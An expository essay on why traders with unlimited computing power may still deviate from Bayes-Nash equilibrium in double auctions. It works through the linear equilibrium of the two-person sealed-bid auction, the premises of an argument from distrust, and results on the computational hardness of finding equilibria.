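# Why traders with unlimited computing power may still deviate from Bayes-Nash equilibrium

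## Equilibrium in a market with private values

In the simplest double auction, one buyer and one seller bargain over a single object, and each knows only their own value for it. The buyer writes down a bid, the seller writes down an ask, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Larger double auctions work the same way, with many buyers and many sellers. Pennanen (2026) notes in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* that most exchanges for securities, commodities and energy are of this kind.

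In game theory, the standard solution is for the two traders to play a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, a pair of bidding strategies that are each the best choice against the other. Should a trader with enough computing power to find that equilibrium play it, even when the other trader may be unable to find it?

### The parts of a Bayesian game

In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called the player's type. John Harsanyi introduced the idea in three papers in 1967 and 1968. Here the buyer's type is a value, v, which is what the object is worth to him, and the seller's type is a cost, c, which is the least she would accept for it. The types are drawn at random from a probability distribution called the prior.

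A strategy is a rule that gives a bid for every type a player might have. It must cover every type because the seller cannot see the buyer's value v and has to allow for every buyer she might be facing. In *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026), each player chooses a strategy before the types are drawn at random. Each player then learns their own type and follows their strategy for that type.

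If the two trade at price p, the buyer's payoff is v − p and the seller's is p − c. If they do not trade, both get zero. A player's expected payoff is the average over the other side's possible types, weighted by the prior, given the other side's strategy. A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others do. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest.

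Equilibrium is therefore a property of the traders' strategies as a set. Each strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only if all the other traders play their equilibrium strategies. If the seller deviates, the buyer's equilibrium strategy may do well or badly.

The usual justification for this supposition is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) follows ordinary practice in assuming that the prior is common knowledge. *On Equilibria of Bid-Ask Markets* (Wilson, 1984) assumes that the equilibrium strategies are common knowledge too, and describes this as usual in game theory. The definition of equilibrium does not mention knowledge; it requires only that each trader's strategy be a best response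 to the others' strategies. Common knowledge is a strong additional assumption, used to explain how two strangers could come to hold correct beliefs about each other's strategies.

### Solving the two-person case

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed the two-person auction with sealed offers. In the best-known version, the price is halfway between bid and ask, and v and c are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, meaning every number in that range is equally likely. The derivation below follows MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information*, with slightly different notation.

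Suppose the seller's ask rises in a straight line with her cost, starting from L when her cost is zero: s = L + kc. The buyer considers a bid b. He trades if her cost is at most (b − L)/k, which is also the probability of a trade, and the price in those trades averages (3b + L)/4. His expected payoff is therefore

(b − L)/k × [v − (3b + L)/4].

Now let him raise the bid by a tiny amount Δ. Trade becomes more likely by Δ/k, and the extra trades happen at a price of almost exactly b, so each is worth v − b to him. Against that, he pays Δ/2 more in every trade he would have made anyway. At the best bid the gain and the loss balance, which gives the first-order condition:

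(v − b)/k = (b − L)/(2k).

The slope k cancels, leaving

b = (2v + L)/3.

The payoff is concave in b, so this is a maximum. For each value, the buyer chooses the best of all possible bids, and these bids turn out to be a linear function of his value. They depend on the seller's strategy only through the lowest ask she would ever make.

The seller's problem is the mirror image. Let the buyer's bids also lie on a straight line, with slope h and highest bid H, which he makes when v = 1. If she raises her ask s by Δ, she gains Δ/2 in the fraction (H − s)/h of cases in which they trade, and loses a fraction Δ/h of trades, each worth s − c. So

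(H − s)/(2h) = (s − c)/h, which gives s = (2c + H)/3.

In equilibrium each side's belief has to match what the other side really does. The lowest ask is the one at c = 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid is the one at v = 1, so H = (2 + L)/3. Solving the pair gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and hence

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12,

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. A buyer with value 0.8 bids about 0.62 and a seller with cost 0.3 asks 0.45, so they trade at about 0.53. A buyer with value 0.6 bids about 0.48 and a seller with cost 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they do not trade, though a price of 0.5 would have benefited both.

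The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost half the time, but the buyer and seller trade in only 9/32 of all cases, about 28 percent. The trades they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still collect 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the available gains.

### Missing information and missing computation

MIT OpenCourseWare attributes the lost trades to incomplete information. The parties do not know that there is anything to gain, and even with a cleverer procedure for finding out, the buyer would still have a reason to understate v and the seller to overstate c. An unlimited trader, meaning one with free and unlimited computation, can derive every consequence of the prior and the rules, but she cannot see the other side's type, so in equilibrium she loses the same trades as anyone else.

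A bounded trader, whose strategy is limited by computing time, memory or depth of reasoning, may know the prior and the rules and still fail to work out what follows from them. This failure is unlikely in the two-person auction, where the work takes only a page of algebra. But suppose the seller does fail and asks a price equal to her cost.

Her lowest ask is now zero, so L = 0 and the buyer's best reply drops from 2v/3 + 1/12 to 2v/3. A buyer with value 0.8 earns 0.213 on average with the best reply and 0.208 with his equilibrium bid. Both are more than the 0.151 he would expect against an equilibrium seller. The equilibrium bid is no longer his best bid because the seller's strategy has changed, even though the prior, the rules and his information about her cost are the same.

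When the buyer's value v is below 1/4, the equilibrium formula gives a bid above v. This is harmless in equilibrium because no seller asks less than 1/4, so the bid never wins. But if a seller asks her cost, the bid can win, and the buyer may pay more than the object is worth to him. He can avoid this risk by bidding v whenever v is below 1/4. The strategies would still form an equilibrium, but the equilibrium conditions don't require this change.

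### Other equilibria of the same auction

The linear strategies are one equilibrium among many. For any price X between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer bids X if his value is at least X and 0 otherwise, and the seller asks X if her cost is at most X and 1 otherwise. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A buyer who bids above X pays more without gaining any worthwhile trade, and one who bids below X gets nothing. The pair collect 75 percent of the available gains when X is 1/2, and none when X is 0 or 1.

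Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, described two uncountable families of equilibria for the uniform case, one with smooth strategies and one with step functions. The efficiency of these equilibria ranges from "second best", the most that any procedure can achieve when types are private, down to zero. They found this range discouraging for practical use of the auction, unless bargainers in fact use only the linear strategies. There is some sign that people do. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight laboratory experiments, describes the participants' behaviour as qualitatively consistent with the linear equilibrium.

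Having several equilibria is awkward even for a trader with unlimited computing power. Suppose the buyer plays the linear equilibrium and the seller plays the fixed-price one at 1/2. A buyer with value 0.6 bids about 0.48 and the seller asks at least 0.5, so they never trade, whatever the seller's cost. Neither has miscalculated. An unlimited trader can list the equilibria, but choosing among them also requires a view about which one the other trader has in mind, which is a fact about that trader. Chatterjee and Samuelson closed their paper by discussing whether the Nash solution was appropriate.

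### Many traders and continuous bidding

Adding traders changes the problem in two quite different ways, depending on whether they bid once or keep bidding.

If everyone submits a single sealed offer, the market can rank the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, and clear where the two curves cross. Each trader has to think about where they will cross, which depends on everybody's type. But one trader among many can rarely move the price, so there is less to gain from shading. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, by Satterthwaite and Williams, proves for one such market that with m traders on each side, the gap between a trader's equilibrium bid and true value is at most of order 1/m. Doubling the number of traders therefore roughly halves the room for shading, and in a large enough market of this type, equilibrium bids are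 nearly truthful.

In a continuous double auction, traders can post or accept offers at any moment while the market is open, and everyone sees what they do. Wilson tried to construct an equilibrium for such a market. He needed a strategy to specify what the trader does at each moment, given the trader's value and everything that has happened so far, rather than just a bid for each type. He also needed a belief system, which gives each trader's probabilities for the values of everyone still in the market, updated after every event. Traders learn from silence as well as from offers. For example, a buyer who has let a good ask go by probably has a low value, but how low depends on that buyer's strategy. The beliefs therefore depend on the strategies, while the strategies have to be best replies given the beliefs, and both conditions have to hold at every moment and after every history.

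Wilson made progress by greatly simplifying the problem. Each trader buys or sells one unit, posted prices expire immediately, all sellers share a strategy and so do all buyers, and the past matters only through current beliefs. Even with these assumptions, he checked only necessary conditions for equilibrium and warned that the construction might still fail. He also had no theory of the endgame, when a single buyer or seller is left and faces no competition.

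Ruijgrok (2012), in *A single-item continuous double auction game*, fully solves a simplified case with infinitely many buyers and sellers and a single sale. At each step, chance picks a trader to post an offer. The auction ends as soon as a bid meets an ask, and the price is whichever of the two was posted first. The most important simplification is that all traders must fix their offers before the auction starts and cannot revise them. When supply and demand are straight lines, this game has at most one equilibrium, and Ruijgrok gives explicit formulas for it. If values and costs are uniform on 0 to 1, every trader who has any chance of trading bids 2v/3 + 1/12 as a buyer or asks 2c/3 + 1/4 as a seller, as in the well-known linear equilibrium of the sealed-bid double auction with one buyer and one seller. The match is something of a coincidence, since the two games have different solutions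 for other distributions.

Ruijgrok also shows that there is no equilibrium in which everyone who can afford the competitive price, where supply equals demand, offers it. If all the other buyers bid that price, a buyer who bids very slightly more gives up almost nothing and trades noticeably more often.

The model of Hossain and colleagues keeps many rounds of trading and has a unique equilibrium that a computer can find efficiently, provided the prior is common knowledge. It relies on similar simplifications to achieve this. Each trader commits to a whole schedule of purchases based only on their type, and a simple equation, in which prices rise with total demand, replaces the matching of individual bids and asks. In both models, traders cannot respond to what they see during trading, although traders on a real exchange spend most of the day doing so.

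Ruijgrok found almost nothing but experiments and simulations on the full continuous auction, with repeated sales and offers that anyone can revise, and Gjerstad and Dickhaut describe the theoretical literature on bargaining in double auctions as small. Much of what economists know about these markets therefore comes from laboratories and from contests between programs, such as the tournaments that Miller, Palmer and Rust held at the Santa Fe Institute from 1990. Theorists have made progress on prices by assuming that traders don't act strategically. Pennanen proves that repeated double auctions lead towards competitive prices if traders always bid exactly what a trade is worth to them.

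Using numerical methods, Bichler and colleagues can approximate in seconds the equilibria of standard one-shot auctions with symmetric bidders, although exact equilibria can be intractable even in some one-shot auctions. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) extend the approach to games with several stages, where they say equilibrium strategies are rarely known. Their programs learn the strategies by playing against themselves. Bichler and colleagues report that equilibrium analysis has stayed in academic research and that bidders in real auctions rarely use it.

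## The argument for deviating, premise by premise

A buyer who has worked out the linear equilibrium knows what to bid against a seller who has worked it out too. If he doubts that she has, he has to work out his best bid again from what he now expects her to ask. This is the argument for deviating, and it applies even to a buyer with unlimited computing power because the doubt is about the seller's ability.

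### Where the argument comes from

The doubt comes from research on double auctions around the Santa Fe tournament. The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), the invitation to submit trading programs, said that no one had yet produced a formal game-theoretic analysis of the dynamic auction because the game is so complex. The organisers offered $10,000 in prizes, divided in proportion to trading profits, and hoped to learn from the programs what theory had not yet shown. One of their questions was whether a program could profit from information about its opponents.

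The organisers meant the opponents' habits as well as their private values. In their sample game, a seller might notice that a rival always offers 10 points below the standing offer. Prices are whole numbers, only the lowest offer stands, and only its owner may accept the standing bid. If the other sellers hold back, she can therefore make the lowest offer by going 11 points below, and has no reason to go lower. She learns that number by watching her rival, and it doesn't help her against a seller without the habit. The organisers also described waiting until a deal looks close and then jumping in, and warned that this requires a good knowledge of what the others will probably do.

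*Toward an Agent-Based Computational Modeling of Bargaining Strategies in Double Auction Markets* (Chen, 2000) describes the view that these researchers were questioning. Economists had treated it as a "null hypothesis" that the trading they observe is the play of a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but theorists knew little about how someone playing one would trade. *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets* (Chen and Tai) argues that if traders do play equilibrium strategies, economists need to know more about those strategies, "if they exist". It cites *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) for this point. That paper compared 30 programs to see which kinds of strategy did well.

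Gjerstad and Dickhaut criticized Wilson's equilibrium model of the continuous auction more sharply, concluding that it overstates the rationality needed to explain how prices form. People enter market experiments with very little information about the market or the strategies they are likely to meet. The model assumes that traders' beliefs about each other are common knowledge, but nobody knows even what those beliefs are. Gjerstad and Dickhaut also cited John Ledyard, who showed in 1986 that Bayes-Nash equilibrium can account for any outcome in which nobody plays a dominated strategy (one that some alternative always matches or beats), unless the researcher controls the players' preferences and prior beliefs. Watching people trade without those controls is therefore a weak test of the null hypothesis.

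These objections are to equilibrium as a description of what traders do. Battiston (2010) goes further in *Rational or smart?*, a thesis on sealed-bid auctions, and considers what a trader should do if the others may not play the equilibrium. Battiston calls a player's expectation that some opponents will not play a Nash equilibrium "distrust", and holds that the player must sometimes depart from equilibrium to get the best expected result, given what that player assumes. The full argument, for a trader with unlimited computing power, is best read as a reconstruction from these pieces rather than a theorem with a single author.

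### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the other players' equilibrium strategies, and not to every strategy they might use.
2. Some traders may be unable to compute their equilibrium strategies.
3. The unlimited trader gives this some positive probability.
4. A rational trader chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff on the beliefs that trader actually holds.

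The conclusion is that the unlimited trader may do better with some other strategy than the equilibrium one.

**Best replies.** Premise 1 follows from the definition of equilibrium. In some games, one strategy is best whatever the others do. An example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Battiston notes that distrust has no effect there. Distrust can matter in a double auction with a midpoint price, because a buyer's own bid moves the price he pays.

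The premise is weaker than it looks, though, because an equilibrium strategy can also be a best reply to many strategies that are not part of any equilibrium. For example, a seller who can't solve the game might simply add 1/4 to her cost. At a cost of 0.6 she asks 0.85 instead of the equilibrium 0.65, and so loses trades she should have made, which hurts the buyer too. But the buyer's best bid depends on her strategy only through her lowest possible ask, which is 1/4 in both cases. He should still bid 2v/3 + 1/12, even though he is certain that she is not playing the equilibrium.

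The four premises therefore imply the conclusion only if the trader's best reply to everything he believes differs from the equilibrium strategy. A buyer who thinks the seller may be bounded must also give some weight to a rule the seller might follow that would change his own best bid. If he considers several such rules, their effects must not cancel out.

**Inability to compute.** The evidence for premise 2 is strong for continuous auctions, where even specialists have not managed to calculate the equilibrium, but weak for small sealed-bid auctions. *Price Discovery Using a Double Auction* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2015) shows with theorems and numerical experiments that one type of sealed-bid auction has simple equilibria even in small markets, including cases where the traders' information is correlated. A trader is more likely to work out a simple strategy, or to learn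 it through practice, than a complex one.

Practice matters because computing an equilibrium is different from playing one. A seller might arrive at the right ask after a hundred auctions without being able to write down the equations, or might be able to solve them and not bother. The buyer's payoff depends on what the seller asks, so the argument requires only that some traders may not play their equilibrium strategies. Being unable to compute those strategies is one reason they might not.

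In *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks*, Benthall and Chuang (2012) built a game in which the premise is true by construction. Each player submits a program that reads a payoff table and picks a strategy. The table is then drawn at random and describes a symmetric zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Player A's program is allowed enough time to find an equilibrium. Player B's program must be faster than any that reliably finds a best reply to A's. If A plays the equilibrium, B cannot win on average in any table, and in some tables B's program chooses badly and loses, so A's expected payoff is positive.

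A profits from B's weakness here without deviating. Deviating would be worthwhile only if it earned even more, and to find such a deviation A would have to know something about what B's program does when it fails. The double auction is not zero-sum, so a player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy can lose when the other deviates. If the seller adds 1/4 to her cost, both she and the buyer who keeps to his equilibrium bid lose money.

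**Positive probability.** The prior in the two-person auction doesn't cover whether each trader can work out the equilibrium. Even with unlimited computing power, the buyer can't deduce the seller's competence from the rules, just as he can't deduce her cost. He can rule out a deviation by her only if he is certain that she will play her equilibrium strategy. Common knowledge of the equilibrium strategies would make him certain, but Gjerstad and Dickhaut found no grounds for that assumption in the laboratory.

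The suspicion can move both traders away from equilibrium even when it is wrong. Suppose both can compute the equilibrium, but the buyer feels sure that the seller will ask her cost. He then bids 2v/3, so his highest possible bid falls from 3/4 to 2/3. If she knows this, her best ask falls from 2c/3 + 1/4 to 2c/3 + 2/9.

It is harder to say how large the probability should be. Past behaviour is some guide, but a capable opponent may have reasons to look incapable. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) models agents with different amounts of computing power and lets them pretend to have less than they do. In one example, Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Once the agents can pretend, the game no longer has a Nash equilibrium, because neither can reliably predict the other.

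**Expected payoff on actual beliefs.** Premise 4 is close to a definition of rational choice under uncertainty, but it can be hard to apply. A trader who meets a stranger may have no definite probabilities for the endless ways the stranger could fall short of equilibrium. Battiston concedes that the space of possible strategies is so complex that only observational data could really justify a model of it, and then uses a simple model of errors as a plausible picture of what a bidder might expect. A trader with no such picture might prefer a bid that does tolerably well whatever happens, but the premise excludes that preference by assumption.

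The seller affects the buyer's payoff only through her ask, so he needs only a probability distribution over asks. He does not have to know whether a low ask would come from a low cost or from a failed calculation. Gjerstad and Dickhaut designed simulated traders that work this way. Each one uses past bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely a given offer is to be accepted, then makes the offer with the highest expected surplus. They do not estimate the other traders' costs, values or strategies.

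Finding the best reply to a fixed belief is usually easier than finding an equilibrium, because it takes only one maximisation. A trader with modest computing power could therefore do this too. Assuming unlimited computing power rules out the explanation that the trader deviated because the equilibrium was too hard to find.

### A buyer who doubts the seller

The two-person auction shows how much the doubt matters. Suppose the buyer believes that the seller will ask her cost, c, with probability p and the equilibrium price, 2c/3 + 1/4, with probability 1 − p.

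Sellers who ask their true cost are common in the literature. In *Co-Evolving Trading Strategies to Analyze Bounded Rationality in Double Auction Markets*, Chen, Zeng and Yu put between one and four learning buyers into a simulated market with four sellers who always ask their true cost. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, study two-player double auctions with naive traders, in theory and by experiment. Some sellers would ask their cost even if they had calculated a more profitable ask, because they dislike misstating what a thing is worth to them. The buyer's calculation is the same whatever the seller's reason for asking her cost.

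Against the cost-asking seller, a bid of b leads to a trade with probability b, at an average price of 3b/4. It earns

b × (v − 3b/4).

Against the equilibrium seller, the same bid leads to a trade with probability (3/2)(b − 1/4), at an average price of 3b/4 + 1/16. It earns

(3/2)(b − 1/4) × (v − 3b/4 − 1/16).

The buyer's expected payoff is p times the first amount plus 1 − p times the second. If he raises his bid slightly, the first amount changes at the rate v − 3b/2 and the second at the rate (3/2)(v − 3b/2 + 1/8). At the best bid the weighted sum of these rates is zero:

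p(v − 3b/2) + (1 − p)(3/2)(v − 3b/2 + 1/8) = 0.

Solving for b gives

b = 2v/3 + (1 − p)/(12 − 4p).

The formula holds for any buyer with v of at least 3/8, because his best bid is then at least 1/4 whatever p is. A buyer with a lower value may do best to ignore the equilibrium seller, who never asks less than 1/4, and choose his bid only for the case where he meets the other seller.

The extra term is 1/12 when p is 0, as in equilibrium, and falls to 0 when p is 1. A buyer with value 0.9 bids 0.683 if he is sure that the seller plays her equilibrium strategy, 0.65 if he thinks the two kinds of seller are equally likely, and 0.60 if he is sure that the seller asks her cost.

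The buyer offers less to the more generous seller because raising his bid wins him fewer new trades with her. Her asks are spread over a wider range, so a slightly higher bid brings in only two thirds as many new trades as it would with the equilibrium seller. It would also make him pay more in slightly more of his existing trades, since at a bid of 0.683 he trades with her in 68 percent of cases, against 65 percent with the equilibrium seller. If he assigns a probability of one half to facing the generous seller, his bid moves by less than half of the full distance, because the equilibrium seller responds more to a change in the bid and so counts for more in the calculation.

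The gain is tiny. If the buyer is right that she asks her cost, the best bid earns 1/192 more than the equilibrium bid, whatever his value. For a buyer with value 0.9 that is 0.270 instead of 0.265, about 2 percent. For other values of p, his expected gain from replying to his beliefs is

p²/(96(3 − p)),

which is about 0.001 when p is one half and 0.00004 when p is one tenth. The gain shrinks much faster than the doubt does. A small doubt moves the bid roughly in proportion to p, but the payoff curve is almost flat near its top, so the benefit falls with the square of p. A buyer who found it even slightly troublesome to think about the seller's abilities could reasonably ignore them here.

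### How the gain depends on the seller's rule

The small gain is a result of the rule this seller follows. Others have larger effects, as the payoffs for a buyer with value 0.9 show:

| How the seller sets her ask | Buyer's best bid | Payoff from the best bid | Payoff from the equilibrium bid, 0.683 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: 2c/3 + 1/4 | 0.683 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Cost plus 1/4 | 0.683 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
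| Cost | 0.600 | 0.270 | 0.265 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.308 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0 |

Suppose a seller always asks 0.5, whatever her cost. The equilibrium buyer bids 0.683 and pays about 0.59, but he could bid 0.5, pay 0.5, and earn 30 percent more. If she always asks 0.7, the equilibrium bid is slightly too low to trade, and the buyer should raise it instead.

Every seller below the top row of the table is out of equilibrium, and any of them might be there because she lacks computing power. So a buyer who knows only that the seller is computationally bounded can't tell how far to move his bid, or in which direction. He can still act on a guess about her rule. If he thinks she always asks 0.5 or always asks 0.7, with equal probability, his best bid is 0.7, which earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.154 for the equilibrium bid. But if he bids 0.5 because he is sure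 she always asks 0.5, and she is actually the equilibrium seller, he earns 0.173 instead of the 0.211 he would have earned with the equilibrium bid.

Battiston found a similar dependence in calculations for a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A distrustful bidder faces two rivals who make errors. In one version, the rivals find the right bid but miss it at random. In the other, they misjudge how much each possible bid would earn them. Battiston made the average miss the same size in both. Random misses only make the distrustful bidder's prospects less certain. Misjudged payoffs push the rivals' bids down, because bidding a little too low reduces a rival's payoff less than bidding a little too high, and so looks more attractive. A bidder who expects rivals to misjudge payoffs therefore expects weaker competition and a higher payoff, and shifts towards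 lower bids.

### Other reasons to leave the equilibrium bid

A buyer with value 0.9 may bid 0.60 because he believes that the seller asks her cost, or because he dropped the 1/12 from his algebra by mistake. Only the belief gives him a reason for the bid. In the first case he would go back to 0.683 if he learned that the seller was playing the equilibrium, and in the second if somebody showed him the mistake.

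Battiston similarly separates distrust from error, by contrasting distrust with McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium. In that equilibrium, every player misjudges payoffs to some extent and allows for everyone else's misjudgements. The distrustful bidder calculates without error but expects rivals both to make errors and to fail to allow for anyone's errors. Battiston argues that someone who doubts that others are rational can hardly assume that they are correcting for errors with the same care. The buyer in the worked example likewise expects an able seller to keep to the equilibrium ask and not to adjust it for the buyer's doubts.

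Better information also changes the best bid. If the buyer learned that the seller's cost was 0.2, he could work out that her equilibrium ask is 0.383 and bid exactly that. He would deviate because he trusted her to play her equilibrium strategy, whereas the unlimited trader deviates without that information, because of doubt about other people's reasoning.

The two traders could collude by agreeing beforehand that the buyer will bid his value and the seller will ask her cost. They would then make every worthwhile trade, and each would earn 0.083 on average instead of the 0.070 they earn in equilibrium. But if the buyer expects her to keep the agreement, his best reply is to break it. With a value of 0.9, he would bid 0.60 instead of the 0.90 he promised. He would bid the same against a seller who asked her cost because she didn't know a better strategy. Something outside the auction, such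 as a penalty or the prospect of future dealings, therefore has to enforce the agreement. A deviation based on doubt needs no enforcement, because it is the trader's best reply given what the trader believes.

Disagreement about which equilibrium to play is the hardest case to distinguish from doubt about the other trader's ability. A buyer who expects the seller to follow the fixed-price equilibrium at 0.5 bids 0.5, and so does a buyer who thinks she asks 0.5 out of habit. The first buyer thinks she has solved the game and chosen the fixed-price equilibrium over the linear one. Proof that the seller had unlimited computing power would remove the second buyer's reason for bidding 0.5, but the first buyer still would not know which equilibrium she had chosen.

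## What a limit on computation means

A trader may be unable to compute her equilibrium strategy in any of three senses. She may be unable to find an equilibrium, to find the best reply to a strategy she already knows, or to carry out a strategy she has been given. In the two-person sealed-bid auction, all three tasks are easy. Finding the equilibrium means solving a pair of simultaneous equations, finding the best reply means solving one first-order condition, and carrying out the buyer's strategy means multiplying her value by 2/3 and adding 1/12. In other games, a trader may be able to do one of these tasks but not another.

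### Finding, replying and carrying out

*An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai) describes a game in which the first player names a large number and the second wins by giving its prime factors. The second player knows he should factor the number, and with unlimited computing power he would always win. In practice the first player wins by naming a large random number, because nobody can factor it in a reasonable time.

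The opposite case is a strategy that is hard to choose but easy to follow. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) gives the example of an employer who trains salespeople. She can think as long as she likes about what to teach them, but they have to follow a fairly simple routine when they meet a buyer. A trading firm is in much the same position when it spends months designing a program that has to respond in microseconds.

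Finding a best reply can be very hard when players meet repeatedly, because the opponent's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and Tang (2015) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chen and Tang proved that when one player knows the other's program, and that program runs quickly, deciding whether she can earn a given amount against it is NP-complete.

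NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The hardest of these are the NP-complete problems, and nobody knows a fast method for solving any of them. Such a problem could arise in a game if an opponent's program read a trader's first hundred moves as a proposed solution to a logic puzzle, and cooperated afterwards only if the solution was right. The trader would then have to find a solution, which is hard, even though the program could easily check it. A trader with unlimited computing power would solve the puzzle, so she could profit from knowing the opponent's program, even though the same knowledge would be useless to most traders.

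### Why equilibria are hard to find

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Finding one may still be hard, and in 1994 Christos Papadimitriou introduced the complexity class PPAD for search problems of this kind, in which a solution is guaranteed to exist.

The standard PPAD problem resembles a search through a huge building. One-way corridors join the rooms, and each room has at most one corridor leading in and one leading out. The searcher starts in a room with a way out but no way in, and she must find a dead end or another room where a path begins. Her own path must reach a dead end, because returning to a room she has visited would require an extra way into that room. She has two short programs, one that gives the next room and one that gives the previous room. Nobody knows a shortcut that works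 for every such building. If the room labels are 100 binary digits long, there can be about 10^30 rooms, and walking the path at a billion rooms a second could take 40 trillion years.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it translates efficiently into this puzzle and the puzzle translates efficiently into it. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists, but nobody has proved it.

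Finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching, can still be hard. For two players, a polynomial-time method exists if that amount can be as large as about a third of the largest possible payoff. For any fixed smaller amount, the best known general method takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Aviad Rubinstein showed that, below some fixed level of error, no method can be much faster if the corridor puzzle takes close to exponential time, an assumption called PPAD-ETH. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) still relies on this assumption for its lower bound on running time.

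PPAD-ETH may be less secure than it was. In October 2026 OpenAI said its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar assumption about logic puzzles, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Independent researchers were still examining the claim. The corridor puzzle translates into a logic puzzle of about the same size, so a faster method for logic puzzles would also solve the corridor puzzle faster. PPAD-ETH allows for modest savings, so such a method would refute it only if the speed-up were large enough. The PPAD-completeness theorems need neither assumption.

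Traders would usually rather follow a definite rule than randomise, but a Bayesian game may have no equilibrium in which they all follow definite rules, called a pure equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even with two players in symmetric positions and a uniform prior.

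Their proof turns a covering puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of items and a collection of sets, whether some k of the sets together contain every item. In the game, each player has k equally likely types and can name either a set or an item. Two players who both name sets get 1 each. A player who names an item gets 3 if the other names a set without it, but loses 3k if the other's set contains it. If some k sets do cover everything, each player can name a different one of them for each type. Any item the other player names then has at least a 1/k chance of being in the set named, so naming items loses on average and both players keep naming sets. If no k sets cover everything, the sets a player names always miss some item, and the other player can get 3 instead of 1 by naming it. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

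The types matter because a strategy specifies an action for each of them. With 10 possible bids and 20 types, a trader has 10^20 pure strategies, even though the list of bids and types is short. Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that it is NP-hard to tell whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium. Equilibrium selection is difficult even for an unlimited trader who can list all the equilibria of the sealed-bid auction. A bounded trader in a game that is harder to analyze may not know that there is more than one equilibrium.

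### Hardness in auctions

These theorems cover games in general, but an auction has much more structure than an arbitrary table of payoffs. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) has the closest results. It studies auctions where bidders can have any value within a range but must choose from a fixed list of bids. It proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the bidders have subjective priors, meaning that two bidders may disagree about how a third bidder's value is distributed. Finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, a related class for problems whose exact answers may involve irrational numbers. The paper also gives an efficient method for a special case with a fixed number of bidders and bids.

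In *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024) study auctions where both values and bids come from fixed lists. With subjective priors, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, and finding a mixed one is PPAD-complete. But if bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, an efficient algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

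Subjective priors are an unusual assumption, so later work examined whether the hardness depends on them. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (Chen and Peng, 2023) proves PPAD-completeness with a common prior, but lets the auctioneer use elaborate rules for ties. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the bidders' values may be correlated. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (2026) covers symmetric cases where equilibria can be computed efficiently, and notes how much of the earlier hardness came from subjective or correlated beliefs.

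The plain textbook auction is easy to solve, but it becomes hard when the bidders' beliefs or the rules are complicated enough. None of these theorems is about a double auction. They make it plausible that a realistic double auction is hard to solve too, but the more direct evidence is that specialists have tried to solve the continuous version and failed.

A hardness theorem is also about the worst games in an infinite family, so it doesn't show that any particular auction is hard. Someone can solve a single auction once and publish the answer, as Chatterjee and Samuelson did, and every trader can then look it up. Bichler and colleagues approximate the equilibria of standard auctions in seconds, which is consistent with the theorems above. But the hard games are not just a few exceptions. Xi Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that two-player games probably remain hard even after small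 random changes to the payoffs.

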